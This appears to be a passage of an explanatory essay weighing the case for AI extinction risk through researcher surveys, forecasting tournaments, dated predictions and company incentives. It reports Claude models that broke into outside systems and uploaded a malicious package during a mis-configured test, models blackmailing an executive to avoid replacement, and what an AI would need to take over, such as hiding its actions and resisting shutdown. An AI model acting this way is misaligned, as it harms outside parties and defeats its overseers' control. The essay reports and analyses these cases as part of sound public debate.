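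AI systems also do things their developers don't want. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four cases in which the company's Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models were told they were in a simulation, but a set-up mistake had connected them to the internet. They discounted signs that their surroundings were real and carried on. One uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned and reckless, but found no attempt to hide it.

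These incidents show that a model can do damage without hatred of people or a wish for power, and that it can get access to the outside world through an ordinary human mistake. But the models were pursuing their assigned tasks, and nobody lost control of them permanently.

The case that humans could permanently lose control of AI rests mostly on theoretical argument. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and without being switched off, so a system might resist control whatever its goal was. Researchers call this instrumental convergence. Some contrived experiments support the idea. In 2025 Anthropic put models from several developers in charge of email at a fictional company, and many of them sometimes blackmailed an executive to avoid being replaced. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, an assessment by experts from many countries, concluded that existing systems could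 not cause a loss of control. Axios explains that AI systems would first have to get much better at planning over long periods, hiding their actions and resisting shutdown.

Nobody has evidence for the final link, and people can easily underestimate how much it requires. A plague that killed 99.99 percent of humanity would leave about 800,000 people alive. *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from the American research organisation RAND, examines whether AI could kill everyone with nuclear weapons, engineered germs or deliberate heating of the climate. The researchers found that this would be immensely difficult but could not rule it out. Among other things, the AI would need an aim that led it to kill everyone and the ability to keep running without human maintenance.

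A reader of Astral Codex Ten raised the same practical difficulty, arguing that machines need electricity, spare parts and factories, and that people can easily sabotage supply chains. The reader added that many people in rural areas already produce their own food and power. A possible reply is that an AI system could wait until robots could do all the necessary work, but then it would have to stay undetected, or at least unstoppable, for longer.

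Still, this chain differs from the earlier ones because an AI system with the goal of killing everyone could look for survivors and change its methods when one failed. Smoke from a nuclear war could not do this, and a failed payroll system would not stop anyone from growing food. It is therefore at least possible to explain why the damage from AI would not stop at collapse, which almost nobody managed to do for Y2K.

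### Objections to the chain

LeCun, the best-known sceptic among leading AI researchers, has long argued that a desire to dominate comes from human evolution, not from intelligence. He expects engineers to make AI safe gradually, as they did with jet engines, by building systems with suitable goals and fixing their faults.

The instrumental convergence argument partly answers this objection, because it requires only that an AI have a goal people might interfere with, not a desire to dominate. The comparison with jet engines is a stronger objection. Engineers learned from crashes, and AI companies can learn from models that break into the wrong computer. The comparison would fail only if people couldn't recover from the first serious loss of control, which depends on how suddenly dangerous abilities appear.

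Besides doubting the probabilities, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broader objection in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish what a system can do from the power people give it. Even a brilliant system could do little if it had no authority over anything important. Hospitals, banks and armies adopt new technology slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous, which leaves time to add safeguards.

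Their account fits most past technologies, including electricity, which took decades to transform factories. It fits the Claude incidents less well, because nobody decided to give those models access to outside companies. Competition may also push companies to hand over authority sooner than is wise. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* wrote that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

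### Surveys of AI researchers

The third test is whether specialists agree, and surveys show that they don't. Grace and colleagues ran the best-known survey in October 2023. According to AI Impacts, the organisation behind it, 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal responded, 15 percent of those reached. One question asked for the probability of AI "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 people who answered it gave a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is much higher because some respondents gave very large numbers.

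The survey of Y2K professionals did not include extinction among its possible answers, while the AI survey combined extinction and disempowerment in a single number. The response rates were similar, at about 17 percent for Y2K and 15 percent for AI.

In the 2024 survey that Scott Alexander cites, which used the same wording, more than half gave at least 10 percent. But a team at University College London got a very different impression that summer by asking another question. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, invited 99,516 authors of AI papers and analysed 4,260 responses. About 7.6 percent of those invited had started the survey. The team asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and sorted 3,718 written answers by topic:

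| Main worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Loss of jobs | 7.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |

In the same survey, 87 percent thought the benefits of AI equaled or outweighed the risks. O'Donovan and colleagues concluded that most researchers see AI as a normal technology.

Both results can be true. A researcher who gives extinction a 5 percent chance may still worry most about misinformation, which is already common. The London survey is good evidence that extinction did not preoccupy researchers in the field in 2024, but it doesn't show how likely they thought extinction was.

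Newer surveys cover questions other than extinction. In June, MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) announced a study of 272 specialists from 37 countries. According to a chart in Axios, they put the chance of catastrophic harm by 2030, if companies carried on as they were, at 21.5 percent from dangerous AI capabilities and 12.8 percent from false information. The second figure shows that "catastrophic" here must include outcomes far milder than extinction. In November, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems, though people can want that for many reasons besides extinction.

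Experts may disagree partly because some are unfamiliar with AI safety concepts. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found two camps, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and another that saw it as an uncontrollable agent. Only 21 percent of those surveyed had heard of instrumental convergence, and the least worried tended to know least about these concepts. But this could also be because people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about them.

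### How far to trust the percentages

Small changes in wording can make these probabilities inconsistent. In the 2023 survey, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or disempowerment was 5 percent. When some respondents were asked about the chance that people's inability to control AI would lead to either outcome, the median was 10 percent. The second estimate should have been lower, because this is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction or disempowerment.

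A survey published by the Forecasting Research Institute in 2023 produced a much larger discrepancy. Respondents put the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 5 percent when they answered in percentages, but the median was about 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in so many".

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main professional society for AI, also complained that the 2023 survey's questions reflected the viewpoint of people who already feared extinction, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*.

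Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, argues that a figure like Hubinger's 10 percent sounds scientific but has no data to support it. She is right that nobody has calculated it. But she reports it as the chance of destruction by 2030, although Hubinger said within a decade, and this makes his claim sound more alarming than it was.

These objections apply equally to very low numbers. LeCun has no more data to support an estimate of 0.01 percent than Hubinger has to support 10 percent. Before the first atomic test, and before the particle colliders started, physicists could explain from known physics why a catastrophe should not happen. AI researchers have no comparable argument for superintelligence. The percentages are best read as a sign that many specialists are not confident superintelligence would be safe, and the difference between 5 percent and 20 percent deserves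 little weight.

### The forecasting tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 to get better estimates. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part in four stages. They made forecasts, discussed them in teams and revised them, with rewards both for accuracy and for arguments that made others more accurate.

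The median AI expert put the chance of extinction by AI before 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster at 0.38 percent, according to the Longterm Wiki. Months of discussion barely narrowed this eightfold gap, and some participants later blamed the discussion itself. One wrote on Astral Codex Ten that only about a third of his group had joined in. Another, more sceptical about AI risk, thought most of the worried participants understood machine learning only superficially.

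The institute then brought together a smaller group to debate AI alone, and they hardly changed their estimates either. By the end, the median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was about 20 percent among the worried group and about 0.12 percent among the sceptics. But the sceptics gave much higher chances of a terrible outcome over the next thousand years, so the two sides disagreed partly about how fast AI would change the world.

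The experts have so far predicted the speed of AI progress better than the superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute compared both groups' forecasts with AI's actual results on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The experts had given those results an average probability of 24.6 percent, and the superforecasters 9.7 percent. Superforecasters who thought extinction unlikely because AI would develop slowly should now be less confident, but these results are not evidence for or against the view that even a very capable AI could not kill everyone.

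Across all subjects, though, the experts were no more accurate than the superforecasters. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than simply predicting no change, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen.

People who fear extinction from AI don't necessarily exaggerate how fast it is improving. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports on a group of forecasters, three-quarters of whom put the chance of "extremely bad" outcomes from human-level AI, such as extinction, above 10 percent. The group's median forecasts for 2025 on benchmarks related to AI research were mostly accurate.

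### Outside assessments

There is still little independent review. The International AI Safety Report and RAND's study are both more cautious than Hubinger, and neither endorses a probability of extinction. METR can test public models itself but depends on companies for information about unreleased ones. Anthropic gave METR internal data for the November report on faster progress, then redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers go faster. That may be a good reason, but it prevents other outsiders from checking the conclusion.

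At Brookhaven and CERN, critics complained that the reviewers were too close to the project, but the reviewers published their arguments, so other physicists could check them for mistakes. Outsiders can't do the same for an AI system if the company keeps the data secret.

### Have AI warnings already failed?

Most of the warnings were about later systems than the ones Kevin Roose was referring to when he complained that companies keep releasing AI systems and none has ended the world. Coxon told CNN that he was afraid of AI making itself more intelligent, not of what existing models could do.

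In 2019 OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-2, an early language model, because it was worried about misinformation and other misuse, not extinction. People often cite the delay as a false alarm. In 2023 The Future Society, a non-profit, proposed strict rules for models above a certain size because such models might pose an existential risk if badly misaligned. Meta had already released a model above that size, and it caused no such harm. The limit was probably far too low, but The Future Society proposed it as a precaution and did not predict a disaster.

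Predictions with dates are a better test:

| Who and when | Prediction | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 1999 | Nanotechnology arrives and by default destroys humanity | 2010 | Failed |
| Yudkowsky, 2017 | AI ends the world (a bet with the economist Bryan Caplan) | 1 January 2030 | Open |
| Hinton, 2023 | AI becomes smarter than people in 5 to 20 years | 2043 | Open |
| Coxon, 2026 | AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade | About 2030 | Open |
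| Hubinger, 2026 | Over 10% chance that AI kills everyone within a decade | September 2036 | Open |

Yudkowsky's failed forecast is a fair point against him. He was about 20, had no expertise in nanotechnology and was not writing about AI, but he reasoned much as he does now, from a powerful new technology to extinction by default. The bet is less informative than it looks, because people accept bets for various reasons. An appeal on Twitter for specific AI doom predictions that had already failed turned up none, but it mostly reached people who also worried about AI doom.

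So it is too early to call the main warnings false alarms, but they are also hard to test. People who fear AI have predicted rapid progress, AI that speeds up AI research, and models that act against their developers' wishes, and all three have now happened to some degree. But all three would also be likely if AI became powerful and never killed anyone on purpose. Few of the people giving these warnings have said what observation, other than humanity surviving for a long time, would persuade them they were wrong.

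Some forecasters have revised their views. Researchers' combined forecast of when AI would have an even chance of outperforming people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047 between the 2022 and 2023 surveys by Grace and colleagues, a period that included the release of ChatGPT. But in the tournament, neither camp changed its forecast of extinction much, even though participants were rewarded for persuading the other side.

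### Who gains from the warnings

A company that says its product could end the world is also telling investors that the product is extremely powerful. The company may hope for regulations that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. Critics had good reason to raise these concerns in September 2026, when Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public.

The researchers who issued the warnings denied that they were marketing. Drake Thomas of Anthropic wrote that he would give up all his shares for a 1 percent better chance of survival, but that claim is hard to check. Coxon's resignation and his attack on his former employers are more convincing because they did not obviously benefit Anthropic. Companies also have commercial reasons to play down a danger, and Coxon said that executives and senior researchers sounded calmer in the press than in private.

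The London survey in Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* offers some evidence on whether the fear is mainly a sales technique. If it were, it should be more common among people who work for AI companies, but the share who worried most about existential risk was about the same in universities as in industry.

Sceptics have interests as well. LeCun founded an AI company, AMI Labs, and Sarah Guo invests in AI start-ups. Unlike Thomas Edison, who warned the public about a rival's product, AI companies warn about their own products. But they keep building them, which makes it hard to know how seriously their leaders take the warning.

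### The missing remedy

The final test is whether a remedy is known. Programmers knew how to repair a two-digit date, and chemical companies could replace CFCs. Nobody knows how to ensure that a superintelligent system would do what people want. Hubinger, whose job is to work on this problem, wrote that Anthropic does not yet have a plan to solve it and is "not clearly on track".

Slowing down would allow more time to look for one. On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human abilities. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the companies would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested measuring capability by how well a model predicts text. Jared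 Kaplan of Anthropic offered to collaborate, but said this measure misses much of what makes models capable and would be easy to game.

An agreement could benefit the leading companies by holding back competitors who are catching up, but it would also restrict their own most valuable future products, so the proposal is not obviously self-serving. If governments or companies adopted effective limits and no disaster followed, people would disagree about whether the limits had been necessary, as they still do about the Y2K repairs.
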